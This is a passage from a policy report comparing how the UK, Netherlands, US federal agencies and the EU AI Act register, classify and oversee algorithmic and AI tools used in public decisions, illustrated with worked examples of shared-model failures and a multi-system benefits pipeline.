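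The UK register sometimes shows which supplier's model a tool uses. Short descriptions on its main page, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, show that the probation service compares faces with Amazon's Rekognition, that immigration judges dictate decisions into Microsoft's speech service, and that another tool checks photographs of installations with Google's Vision software. The full template also has fields for suppliers, model names and versions. Reading all 136 records at 10 minutes each would take about 23 hours, or a little over three working days. Tesseract Academy's download shows that a small team could turn the records into a searchable table, which would cut this to minutes.

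A search can find only what departments have written down, however. Here is one plausible way for the eight users to appear in the British register:

| Users of the faulty model | Number | Does a search for the model find them? |
|---|---|---|
| Departments whose records name the model | 2 | Yes |
| A department that names only the product built on it | 1 | No |
| A department that withheld the model's name | 1 | No |
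| An agency that hasn't published its record yet | 1 | No |
| A police force, which doesn't have to publish | 1 | No |
| Departments that use the model only for internal notes | 2 | No |

The overseer finds two of the eight. The internal notes may matter less, though a missing date in a summary of a case meeting could still affect someone. The department that names only the product is a harder case because its staff may not know which model the product contains. Under the guidance in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, departments should describe each supplier's part when a tool comes through several companies, but a supplier can change the model it buys without telling its customers.

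In the Netherlands, entries usually describe the data and how the algorithm works, and they include a field for the supplier's name. But at the 2024 registration rate, an overseer looking for the suppliers of eight systems would probably have found none. If each system independently had a 5% chance of being registered, the chance that none of them appeared would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Finding every user of a shared model requires a far more complete register than informing the public does. If half of all systems are registered, the chance of finding all eight users of a shared model is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. At 90% registration the chance is 43%, and it exceeds 90% only when about 99% of systems are registered. These figures assume that each system is registered independently, but departments with similar habits will tend to register or neglect the same kinds of tools. Even so, the overseer can't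 safely announce that the government has dealt with the fault while an unknown number of users remain.

Someone also needs to be responsible for this job. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British standard, would be the obvious candidate, but the government has since abolished the department it belonged to. In WiredGov's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee warns that the abolition has added to doubts about who leads digital work across government. The committee had recommended a chief digital officer with the rank of a department's top civil servant, but the government's response did not take up the idea.

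### Whom to call

Once the overseer has found a user of the faulty model, the British record should provide the team's name, the job title of the "senior responsible owner" and a shared email address. The guidance recommends a shared address because individuals leave. Using these details is much better than calling a department's switchboard. The Dutch register also has a field for contact details.

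The contact details in a register are still of limited help with an urgent problem. An email sent on Friday evening may not be read until Monday. The tool's owner is responsible for it but may lack the technical access to stop it, or may need someone else's permission. Australia took ten months to pause automatic cancellations, and difficulty finding the right person to contact had little to do with that delay.

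Stopping a tool also requires a replacement. The DWP provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, or about 5,600 every working day. According to its record, claimants previously had to attend an appointment to verify their circumstances. If the model failed and officials went back to checking every advance by hand, at 20 minutes each, the department would need about 267 officials. Otherwise it could pay everyone without this check and accept some fraud, or hold the payments and leave people without money. Someone has to make that choice before the model fails, because claimants who need money for food can't wait while officials decide.

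A register that served this purpose would also need fields for a contact who answers outside office hours, the person with authority to suspend the tool, the steps for suspending it, and how staff will work without it. Most of these details do not belong on a public website. An attacker could use the name of the person who can suspend the tool, and the public gains little from knowing it.

### Reasons to publish less

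The DWP has the strongest reason for secrecy, since it uses its model to find people who are trying to deceive it. It had refused to publish an earlier fairness analysis because doing so might "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", according to *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* by Public Law Project, a legal charity that campaigns on automated decisions. The charity's legal director replied in its *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* that without transparency nobody can evaluate whether a system works reliably, lawfully or fairly.

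As with IPIC, secrecy is easier to justify for the selection criteria than for most other details. Knowing how many requests officials review could also help a fraudster, because a one-in-three chance of a check deters more than a one-in-a-hundred chance. The version number and the method for cleaning data seem much harder to exploit. The department published a fairness assessment in July 2025, which suggests that at least some of its earlier caution was unnecessary.

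Under the *Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, departments should usually give a broader description of sensitive details instead of leaving the field empty. The DWP withheld 17 whole fields in this record. For the model's training data, it could have written "records of past advances, including those later found to be fraudulent", which it comes close to disclosing elsewhere in the record.

Security is a weaker reason for withholding most fields. According to the official guidance, "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence". If a general description of a tool is enough to let an attacker in, the tool was already unsafe. Suppliers sometimes object that a record would reveal commercial secrets, but under the policy, companies that sell tools for decisions about the public should accept this level of openness, and departments should make that clear before they sign a contract.

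Publishing also takes time. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have gathered the information. At four hours each, the 433 systems the Dutch auditors counted would take 1,732 hours, about a year's work for one official. Gathering facts from suppliers and getting approval from lawyers and press officers could easily take several times longer. Even if the work took ten times as long, employing ten officials for a year would be a small expense for a national government, but the work may be a burden for a small agency whose only specialist is also supposed to be checking the systems.

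Outdated entries are the more serious problem, because records need continual updating and nobody notices when the updates stop. Suppose each tool changes its model, data or supplier once a year on average, at unpredictable times, and departments update their records every January. About 39% of the entries will be wrong in some respect by July, and about 63% by December. An outdated version number may not harm a claimant, but an overseer checking which departments use a faulty model could rely on it and clear a department that switched to that model in March.

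Updating different fields in different ways is a better response to outdated records than publishing less, although a shorter record would have fewer details to go out of date. The purpose of a tool and the right to appeal rarely change, so an annual check may be enough. Model versions and suppliers change often, so a department could require suppliers by contract to report each change, and the new version could go straight into an internal list.

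Most objections to disclosure are about publishing records and have little bearing on what a department tells a central overseer in confidence. The guidance already recommends that teams complete a record even if they can't publish any of it. A government could require a full record for every tool, including internal ones, and publish only the parts that are safe to release. It would need to protect the full set of records, because they would show an attacker which supplier to target to disrupt the most departments. Without the records, departments would still depend on that supplier, but the government would learn which ones only after the supplier failed.

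## The United States inventory and its deadline for high-impact systems

Federal agencies in the United States must list their AI systems. They also had until 3 April 2026 to put a set of safeguards in place for the riskiest ones or stop using them. But each agency decides which of its own systems belong in that group, and several changed their decisions around the deadline.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, set the rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum mainly aims to speed up federal adoption of AI, but it keeps many of the safeguards in the Biden administration memorandum it replaced.

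### Which uses count as high-impact

Congress made the inventory a legal requirement in 2022, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. At least once a year, each agency must list its AI uses, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Each entry covers the use of AI for one particular purpose, so a single chatbot can account for several entries.

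The memorandum's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people have written. That would exclude Robodebt, Australia's automatic benefit cancellations, and IPIC, if the Home Office describes IPIC correctly. It would also exclude Anna's housing system, which only compares two incomes. Other laws would still apply to such systems, but a federal agency could run them without listing them in its inventory or applying any of the memorandum's safeguards.

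Uses that must have those safeguards are called high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, health or access to government services.

OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include assessing foreigners who want to enter the country, identifying criminal suspects, deciding whether someone keeps a benefit, detecting fraud against government services and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to its chief AI officer why a use doesn't meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule that conclusion at any time and must show the conclusion to OMB on request. The agency is also supposed to publish a summary.

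### The seven minimum practices

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before deployment against expected real-world results | If it can't see the code or model, it can test the outputs alone |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, and have an official sign to accept the risk | The independent reviewer can work for the same agency |
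| Monitoring | Look for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or its use | Periodic human review applies "where feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret and act on that particular system's output | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight, intervention, accountability and a fail-safe | The fail-safe applies where practicable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | An existing appeals process can serve |
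| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and take account of what they say | The option applies "where appropriate" |

The main oversight requirement, a single sentence, is that agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". OMB doesn't specify how long a reviewer should have for each case, what she should see or whether she can override the system. An agency that gave each reviewer 50 seconds per case could claim to comply, and the memorandum provides little basis for disputing that claim. An agency would find it much harder to claim compliance with the EDPS checklist, which includes a maximum workload per shift.

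A fail-safe limits the damage when a system goes wrong. For instance, a benefits agency might let approvals continue but send every refusal to an official once the error rate passes a set level. OMB exempts safety mechanisms that must act immediately from human approval, but the agency must still decide who is accountable for them.

If a high-impact use lacks any of the seven practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Agencies also need a plan for stopping a system that performs badly. The plan is close to a stopping rule, but OMB lets each agency define bad performance, and an agency that never measures performance won't know when to use the plan.

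### Waivers and pilots

An agency can keep using a system without some of the practices if its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must find, in a written risk assessment of that system, that following a practice would make people less safe overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary.

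Pilot programs are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible.

Waivers are rare. In autumn 2025, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined 20 agency compliance plans. Most described a waiver process, but no agency said it had granted a waiver. FedScoop later found one in use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which waives independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy labels that tool not high-impact, so it didn't need the waiver.

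An agency has little reason to request a waiver when it can conclude that a use isn't high-impact. With a waiver, the agency must admit that a safeguard is missing and renew the waiver every year. Reclassifying the use exempts it from all seven required practices without annual renewal.

### The 2025 inventory

Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025 and labelled 445 of them, or 12%, high-impact. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 215 of the 445 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies said another 110 uses belonged to a category presumed to be high-impact but were not high-impact themselves.

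Press accounts give the growth since 2024 as either about 70% or 105%, because they start from different totals. FedScoop starts from 2,133 uses in 2024, and 3,611 is 69% more than that. Government Executive starts from 1,757, which gives 105.5%. The smaller total is probably an early count, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* put the number at "more than 1,700" at the end of 2024. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) mixes the two, reporting that the total more than doubled from 2,133.

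Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it had started reporting research uses, it told FedScoop. Without NASA, the increase from the larger 2024 total falls to about 51%. The total also includes systems that agencies were still developing or had already retired.

The share of AI uses labelled high-impact varies widely between agencies. It was 59% at the VA, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had the most uses of any agency, at 447, but labelled only two of them high-impact. At the government-wide rate, it would have labelled about 54.

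Differences in their work explain some of this, since a hospital system makes more decisions about individual patients than a research agency does. But HHS dropped the high-impact label from uses that had required extra safeguards in 2024. One of these uses helps the office responsible for refugee children analyse data about the parents or guardians of children separated from their families. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about its labels, so outsiders can't tell whether the use changed or the agency only reassessed it.

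### What agencies did by the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had prepared for the 3 April deadline. The table draws on their answers and on the inventories they had posted when FedScoop published *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said all practices were in place and it had paused or stopped any use that fell short | It labelled only one use high-impact, a tool that removes personal information |
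| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment | High-impact uses not yet deployed needed no risk fields |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring protocols were unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Its two other high-impact entries gave no information about appeals |
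| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records management system | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | It did not respond to FedScoop |
| General Services Administration | Published its inventory late and reported no terminations | The inventory gave no risk levels |
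| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and DHS | Posted no update | Outsiders could not tell whether their high-impact uses complied |

Some of these changes look reasonable. If the VA found that four systems weren't ready and took them out of use, the deadline worked as OMB intended. A general office assistant such as Copilot probably isn't a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, though that depends on what staff ask it to do.

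The Environmental Protection Agency's remaining high-impact use is harder to defend because it was operating without all the required practices. Under the memorandum, the agency should have stopped it or granted a waiver. The agency told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its systems. The memorandum sets no penalty for running a non-compliant system. It also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by such a system would need some other law to challenge the agency.

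The Transportation Department's 2025 compliance plan described a review committee and a dedicated system for tracking high-impact uses and waivers, but the department was among the agencies that still had no update in April.

### Homeland Security's late update

DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July, about three months late. The department, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the new inventory with January's.

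US Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said this may be "the most troubling entry in the set". The safeguards may still exist, but the public can no longer read even the agency's own account of them.

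ICE moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although the same inventory lists it as operating since September 2025. The tool had missed the deadline, which no longer applied once it was classed as a pilot. The pilot exemption requires limited scale and duration, and ICE didn't explain how the tool met either condition. It also deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress". ICE might have cut back its use of the tool, which would justify the change, but it didn't report this in the entry.

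Other changes made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, added the high-impact label to a screening tool and published its safeguards. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews, listed in January as not yet deployed, had been in use since June 2025. The public record was therefore wrong for about a year about a system that could affect what an immigrant appeared to have said.

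ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One screened job applications. The other, the Hurricane Score, had rated immigrants since 2019 on a scale of one to five for how likely they were to disappear while their cases were pending. ICE didn't explain the retirements, so it is unclear whether the deadline had anything to do with them.

### When a human decision removes the safeguards

According to Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, many agencies that rebutted the presumption said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision because a person made the decision and the AI only informed it.

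OMB's wording doesn't support a general exemption of that kind. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. OMB also refers to "a" principal basis, so an official's judgement could be another. Later in the memorandum, OMB recognises that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result, and OMB gives no method for telling the difference.

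Agencies differ in which systems they label high-impact. Officers "may then consider" the Hurricane Score, according to an inventory description quoted in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026). ICE still labelled the score high-impact. DHS removed the label from a tool that uses facial recognition to detect fraud in visa applications, reasoning that it works as an advanced search function. Yet a false match could lead an officer to suspect an honest applicant, just as a high score could lead an officer to suspect an immigrant of planning to disappear.

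In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave a more detailed interpretation for hiring. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, reports that OPM generally doesn't consider AI that helps evaluate applicants high-impact, as long as an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM says that having a human present isn't enough, because the official's own review has to justify the decision.

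This standard is sensible if officials really work this way. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, and an AI tool recommends 20 for interview. An official who spends 5 minutes on each recommended application finishes in 1 hour and 40 minutes. She has independently reviewed those 20, but she has rejected the other 280 solely because of the tool's ranking. To meet OPM's condition for everyone, she would have to spend 25 hours reading all 300 applications, and the tool would save her very little time.

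The exemption is also somewhat circular. It depends on officials reviewing the output independently, but an exempt tool doesn't need the testing, training and monitoring that could show whether they do. Green's survey and the Joint Research Centre's experiment both give reasons to check that officials review independently before relying on them to do so. Froude (2026), an analyst at the campaign group Democracy Forward, similarly calls it a fallacy to treat a DHS tool as low-risk because a human reviews its output, in the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*.

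An agency could measure how much its AI affects decisions. It could take 400 old files in which the AI recommended refusal, hide the recommendation in a random half, and give all of them to officials who haven't seen them before. If officials refuse 12% of the files without the recommendation and 30% of the files with it, the recommendation accounts for 18 of every 30 refusals in the second group. That would be strong evidence that the tool is a principal basis for refusals.

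If the refusal rate rises only from 12% to 13%, the agency has a good case that the AI isn't a principal basis for any particular decision. But over 500,000 decisions a year, that increase means 5,000 more refusals. A test applied to one decision at a time can miss small effects like this one and the one in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

### How wide the category should be

Wirtschafter considers the principal basis test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. When an organisation relies on a score, European law also looks beyond who formally makes the decision.

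Friedler's question is easier to answer, but it would cover many more systems. An official might use AI to search the agency's rulebook, transcribe an interview and correct the spelling in a refusal letter, and each use could count as part of the process. If an agency has 3,000 staff hours a year for testing and assessment, it can spend 300 hours on each of 10 high-impact uses, but only 50 on each of 60. Unless somebody sets priorities, a tool that identifies suspects would then get the same attention as the spelling checker.

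OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argues that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that all AI in hiring was high-impact, and that combining AI with human judgement improves results. Excess caution is harmful if it delays a useful tool, but the high-impact label doesn't ban anything, as OPM itself reminds agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT, who welcomed much of the OPM memo, makes the same point in arguing that the label should apply to tools that recommend candidates.

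Agencies have options between applying all seven practices and applying none. An agency could use Friedler's question to find every system that affects decisions, run a short test like the one with 400 files on those that produce scores or recommendations, and reserve the full set of practices for systems with a large effect or serious consequences. OMB already says that risk management should be proportionate to the risk, and the memorandum doesn't prevent an agency from testing a system it has labelled low-impact.

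DHS used to require human oversight for AI that affected rights or safety and for AI used in significant or final decisions. Under a revised directive, it requires oversight only for high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. If DHS decides that an AI tool isn't a principal basis for a decision because an officer makes the decision, the directive no longer requires human oversight of that tool.

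The revised directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that experts raised concerns about this power. The officer must document the reasons for a waiver and can't override the law or government-wide policy, so OMB's seven practices still apply to high-impact uses. But the officer could apparently lift DHS's own ban on relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches or denials of benefits where no other rule prevents it.

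### What the inventory tells an overseer

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists 23 general fields for the inventory and another nine, on risk management, that apply only to high-impact uses in full deployment. Agencies have to publish their inventories as data files, and OMB combines them, so a central overseer can search the whole government's entries at once.

| Subject | What the fields cover | What they leave out |
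|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The agency, its component and an email address | Who can suspend the system, and how to reach them urgently |
| Supplier | The vendor's name | The model's version |
| Data | Data used for training or evaluation, personal information, and demographic variables in the model | The live records behind each recommendation, and who supplies them |
| Workflow | The problem, the expected benefits, the outputs and the stage of development | Who receives the output, and which later systems use it |
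| Human review | Whether operators have enough training | The number of reviewers, their time per case and the override rate |
| Stopping | Whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe | What sets it off, and how staff work without the system |
| Appeals | Whether an appeals process exists | How many people appeal and succeed |

The inventory's supplier field is an advantage over the British website, which has no filter for suppliers. Government Executive found that 102 of the listed uses involve Microsoft's Copilot and 25 involve Claude, a model made by Anthropic. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. Officials carrying out that order could start with those 25 entries.

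The inventory would probably not identify every use. Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and summarising long reports, unless a use is high-impact. Collective reporting keeps the paperwork manageable, but it could hide a summary that leaves out a claimant's medical report, if the agency regards the summary as routine. The inventory may also name only the company that sold a product, even if the product runs on Claude.

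The data field is less useful for tracing a recommendation flow, because it covers how developers built and tested a model. ICE's ELITE tool, which helps officers find people to deport, reportedly draws addresses from HHS and other government sources, according to Hendrix. An HHS official who finds errors in those addresses needs to know that ICE receives them, but the inventory has no field for that connection. It also has no field for the actions a system takes in other systems, which would matter for AI agents such as those the United Arab Emirates plans to use.

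Most of the nine risk fields are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it has a fail-safe without describing it. No field directly covers human oversight, although OMB lists it among the seven practices. An overseer can therefore find out from the inventory whether operators have been trained, but not whether they have ever rejected a recommendation.

### Auditors' findings and the next inventory

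An inventory can also have every field filled in and still give the public little information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that DHS's inventory contained the required information. But the entries had little detail on how immigration enforcement tools performed, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. GAO's finding came before the April deadline, so it doesn't show whether DHS complied with the requirements that followed.

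A separate GAO report, *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and found that it fully addressed two. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that one of the gaps was how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems that handle sensitive information. An agency could formally meet the monitoring requirement without knowing what a good audit of such a system involves.

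The inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, found an AI use missing from the agency's inventory. The agency had paid the software company Palantir $300,000 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general considers the pilot high-impact, while managers said it wasn't, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot might have been exempt from the seven practices, but agencies must still list pilots, and the agency had reported no high-impact uses.

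The inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI, so it had reported zero without properly searching for them. The agency has accepted recommendations to create such a process and to collect information on all its AI uses at least once a year.

OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory. New guidance from the National Archives could affect what overseers can learn about a system once they find it. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that agencies must decide which AI-related materials to preserve. If an agency keeps an official's final decisions but not the AI recommendations she saw, nobody can later work out how often she disagreed with the AI.

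## Oversight duties in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act puts into law much of what a memorandum requires of American agencies. It makes the builders and users of high-risk AI systems share responsibility for human oversight. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties until December 2027. Until then, the main EU rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which since 2023 has covered some scores that a person later acts on.

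### Who must do what

The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system or supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. An authority that builds a model for its own use is both.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and deciding whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Like the American memorandum, the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so Anna's housing system is probably outside it. The Act would cover a model that learned from past housing applications.

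| Duty | Who must act | What an overseer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The provider builds automatic logs into the system | A record of events for tracing risks and faults |
| Information (Article 13) | The provider writes instructions for use | The system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and input requirements, and help with interpreting its output |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it | Ways to monitor, override and stop it |
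| Use (Article 26) | The deployer assigns overseers, monitors the system and keeps its logs | Training, authority and support |
| Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, assess a system before first using it | An account of who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if the harm occurs |
| Registration (Article 49) | The provider registers the system and a public authority registers its use | An entry in an EU database |

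An authority depends heavily on what its supplier tells it. If the instructions don't mention that a model is less accurate for people with irregular pay, the ministry probably won't cover this when it trains reviewers, and Anna's reviewer will have no particular reason to doubt the recommendation.

The logs may also leave out the information an overseer most needs. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who checked a match. The log for a benefits model might therefore not show whether the reviewer agreed with the recommendation.

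The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the deployer's duties, requires an authority to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for a slow-moving failure such as Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, which continued for almost 27 months. If investigators had started as soon as the cancellations stopped and had only the last six months of logs, they could have traced about 219 of the 985 cancellations, assuming these were spread evenly over the period.

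Article 26 also requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The requirement for support is the closest the article comes to limiting workload. A reviewer with 50 seconds per case could argue that she lacks support, but the ministry could reply that the same article lets it organise its own resources.

The duty to suspend a system is firmer. An authority must suspend a system if it has reason to believe that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, without undue delay. Australia's employment department would have struggled to justify its ten-month wait under such a duty. But the duty covers only risks beyond what is reasonable for the system's purpose,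 and the Act sets no error rate at which a risk becomes unreasonable.

Regulators can fine companies that break these rules. Each member state decides how far they can also fine public authorities.

### An eligibility model, a fraud score and a document checker

Suppose Anna's ministry replaces its housing system with three AI systems from different suppliers. A document checker reads income figures from uploaded payslips. An eligibility model uses those figures to recommend whether to grant the benefit. A fraud model scores each applicant, partly on the difference between their declared income and the figure the checker read.

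The eligibility model is high-risk because Annex III covers its purpose directly. The fraud score is probably high-risk too, if officials use it to decide whether to stop or reclaim a benefit. The document checker might be exempt under Article 6, which excludes an otherwise high-risk system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. A checker that only copies numbers from payslips could qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it doesn't apply to the fraud score.

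The checker's provider decides this itself, much as an American agency decides whether AI is a principal basis for its decisions. The provider must document its reasoning and list the exempt system in the EU database. The Commission originally proposed ending this registration requirement, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The final law kept it but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the entry, so the public can no longer see there why a tool that affects benefit decisions is exempt. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment.

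The ministry would therefore have two sets of instructions, logs, assessments and registrations, and perhaps very little documentation on the checker. Its duties for the eligibility model would be the same if it used no other AI.

Suppose the ministry handles 10,000 applications a year, and the checker misreads 2% of the payslips by treating back pay as regular income. That makes 200 errors. In 120 of these cases, the eligibility model wrongly recommends refusal and a reviewer agrees. The fraud score also flags 80 of the 120 applicants, because their declared income is lower than the figure the checker read.

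If the ministry refuses 1,500 applications in total, the checker's mistakes account for 8% of them, even though each supplier could say that its system works. The checker is 98% accurate, the eligibility model correctly applies what it learned to the incomes it receives, and the fraud score detects a real difference between two numbers. To trace the mistaken refusals to the checker, an overseer would have to match the records of all three systems for each application. The Act doesn't require a common case number, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for matching the logs.

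### Rules that could reveal the connection

A few provisions do refer to other systems, or could lead someone to look at them.

| Provision | What it requires | Why it might miss the checker's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | The provider describes how its system interacts with other software, including other AI systems | The provider prepares this for regulators and need not give it to the ministry |
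| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | The system is as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems | A wrong but plausible income doesn't look like an error |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider analyses interaction with other AI systems "where relevant" | The supplier may not know which other systems the ministry uses |
| Input data (Article 26) | The deployer ensures that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative | The payslips themselves are relevant and correct |
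| Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) | The deployer describes the processes in which it will use the system | It can describe the eligibility model without naming the checker |

Monitoring after sale is the most explicit of these. If the supplier of the eligibility model knew about the checker, it would have to investigate how the checker affects the model's results. It would need the ministry's help to get the checker's records, and possibly a competitor's cooperation. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before most high-risk duties begin. The guidance will include an optional template.

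The ministry is better placed to see the connection because it chose all three systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the assessment starts with a description of the deployer's processes. If the ministry described an application's whole path from payslip to payment, readers could see that both high-risk systems depend on the checker. The ministry would also have to update the assessment if replacing the checker later changed that process.

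Contracting the work out wouldn't remove this duty. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists social services and housing among the public services that private bodies may provide, so private employment service providers like those in Australia would probably have to do an assessment too.

The Omnibus mentions in one place that a system's output can become later input. It lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Anna's ministry has no obligation to check whether the 120 wrong refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group, but it could use this permission to do so. It would have to show that other data would not be enough, protect the sensitive data, and delete them after correcting the bias.

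The EU database should also help an overseer find everyone who uses a faulty product. A public authority's entry must link to the provider's entry for the same system, so an overseer could look up all the authorities that use the eligibility model. This is more than the British register offers. But the entries are linked by product, so the links wouldn't show that eight departments were using the same language model through eight different products. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't read, so campaigners would still have to fight for information about a tool like the Home Office's IPIC if it fell under the Act.

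### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, lists five things that a provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate": understand what the system can and can't do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly; interpret its output correctly; remain aware of automation bias; disregard or reverse an output; and stop the system.

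With these powers, a reviewer can disregard the recommendation by deciding Anna's case from the payslip, override it by replacing the refusal before it takes effect, or reverse a refusal that has already taken effect.

Stopping the system is the most drastic option, and Article 14 requires it to come to a halt "in a safe state". For industrial machinery, this usually means that nothing moves. In a benefits system, stopping all payments would leave people without rent money, so a safe state might involve continuing payments to current claimants while officials decide new applications by hand. The article doesn't define a safe state, so the provider and the ministry would have to agree on one.

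The provision on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, not that the bias be prevented. Awareness may not help much, since a warning didn't make professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment any warier of the biased system than of the fair one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* questions whether the law should address the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

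Article 14 of the AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match can cause some of the worst harm in those fields. Article 14 doesn't require a second reviewer for a decision to refuse someone benefits, however serious the consequences.

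### Effective oversight or only the means for it

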